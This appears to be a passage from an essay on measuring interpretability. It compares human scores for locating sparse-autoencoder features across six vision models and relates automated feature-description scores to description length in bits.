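Sparsity is a poor guide to which individual neurons people will understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit in a vision network, then asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. People's accuracy was only weakly related to how rarely the unit was active, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

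*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a flaw in that test by replacing the strongly activating images with nearly uninformative ones. People should then have been right half the time, but for one network they were right 60 per cent of the time, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. Colin and colleagues therefore asked people to click where a feature would be active in a new image. They tested SAE features from six vision models and analysed answers from 377 people. On their scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

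Five of the six SAEs had the same dictionary size, 7,680, and the same L0, 38. At 7 bits per value, the formula L0 (B + log₂ D) gives each of them about 756 bits per image patch. The scores nevertheless ranged from 71 to 86:

| Vision model | Score for locating features | Variance the SAE captured |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 72% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 73% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 82% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 90% |
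| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 80% |

Explanations of equal length were clearly not equally understandable. Accounting for error doesn't help, because the SAE that captured the most variance had one of the lowest scores. But these SAEs explain different networks, and MDL is meant to choose between explanations of the same network. A fairer test would give people several explanations of one network, with equal error but different lengths.

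The best predictor of a model's score was how tightly its features were concentrated in one area of an image, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A code could use this by giving shorter strings to concentrated features. But the correlation is based on only six models, and the 2023 study found no strong relationship between a similar measure and how well people understood individual units.

Asking people how easy they find an explanation would not be a reliable way to set the code either. When Colin and colleagues also had people describe features in words and rate their own confidence, people were most confident about DINOv2, the model whose features they were worst at locating.

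Automated tests take less work. As *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains, a language model writes a description of a feature from examples, then uses it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The score is the proportion of correct predictions. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, reports that a lower L0 often helps interpretability but worsens reconstruction and some other results, so no single L0 is best for everything. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) likewise found that ordinary TopK SAEs tended to score lower with 128 active features than with 32. But an SAE trained to work at every L0 up to 128 scored almost the same at both levels. With a fixed dictionary, the description at 128 is four times as long as at 32, so a much longer description need not have less interpretable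 features. VPD provides similar evidence, since its subcomponents scored about as well as features from transcoders trained layer by layer, although the two methods describe a network very differently.

These scores could help measure the interpretation cost because they can be converted into bits. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested a language model that keeps only its most active neurons switched on. Its neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. Half of the test examples activated the neuron and half did not, so without a description, it takes 1 bit per example to send whether the neuron activated. If the description is right 86.6 per cent of the time, correcting its mistakes takes about 0.57 bits per example. At 66.7 per cent, it takes about 0.92. The description therefore saves 0.43 bits per example for the sparse model and 0.08 for the ordinary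 one.

This is the second term of a two-part code in which the model is a description in words. The full code length would also include the length of the description, which the score ignores, and measuring it would require examples in realistic proportions, since most neurons in a sparse model are inactive on most text. A language model reads the descriptions in these tests, so a code fitted to the scores would suit people only to the extent that the same descriptions are easy for both. *Sparse Transformer* cites evidence that automated scores agree closely with human judgements of neurons, but those judgements concern one neuron at a time, and an explanation of a network must also show how its parts work together.
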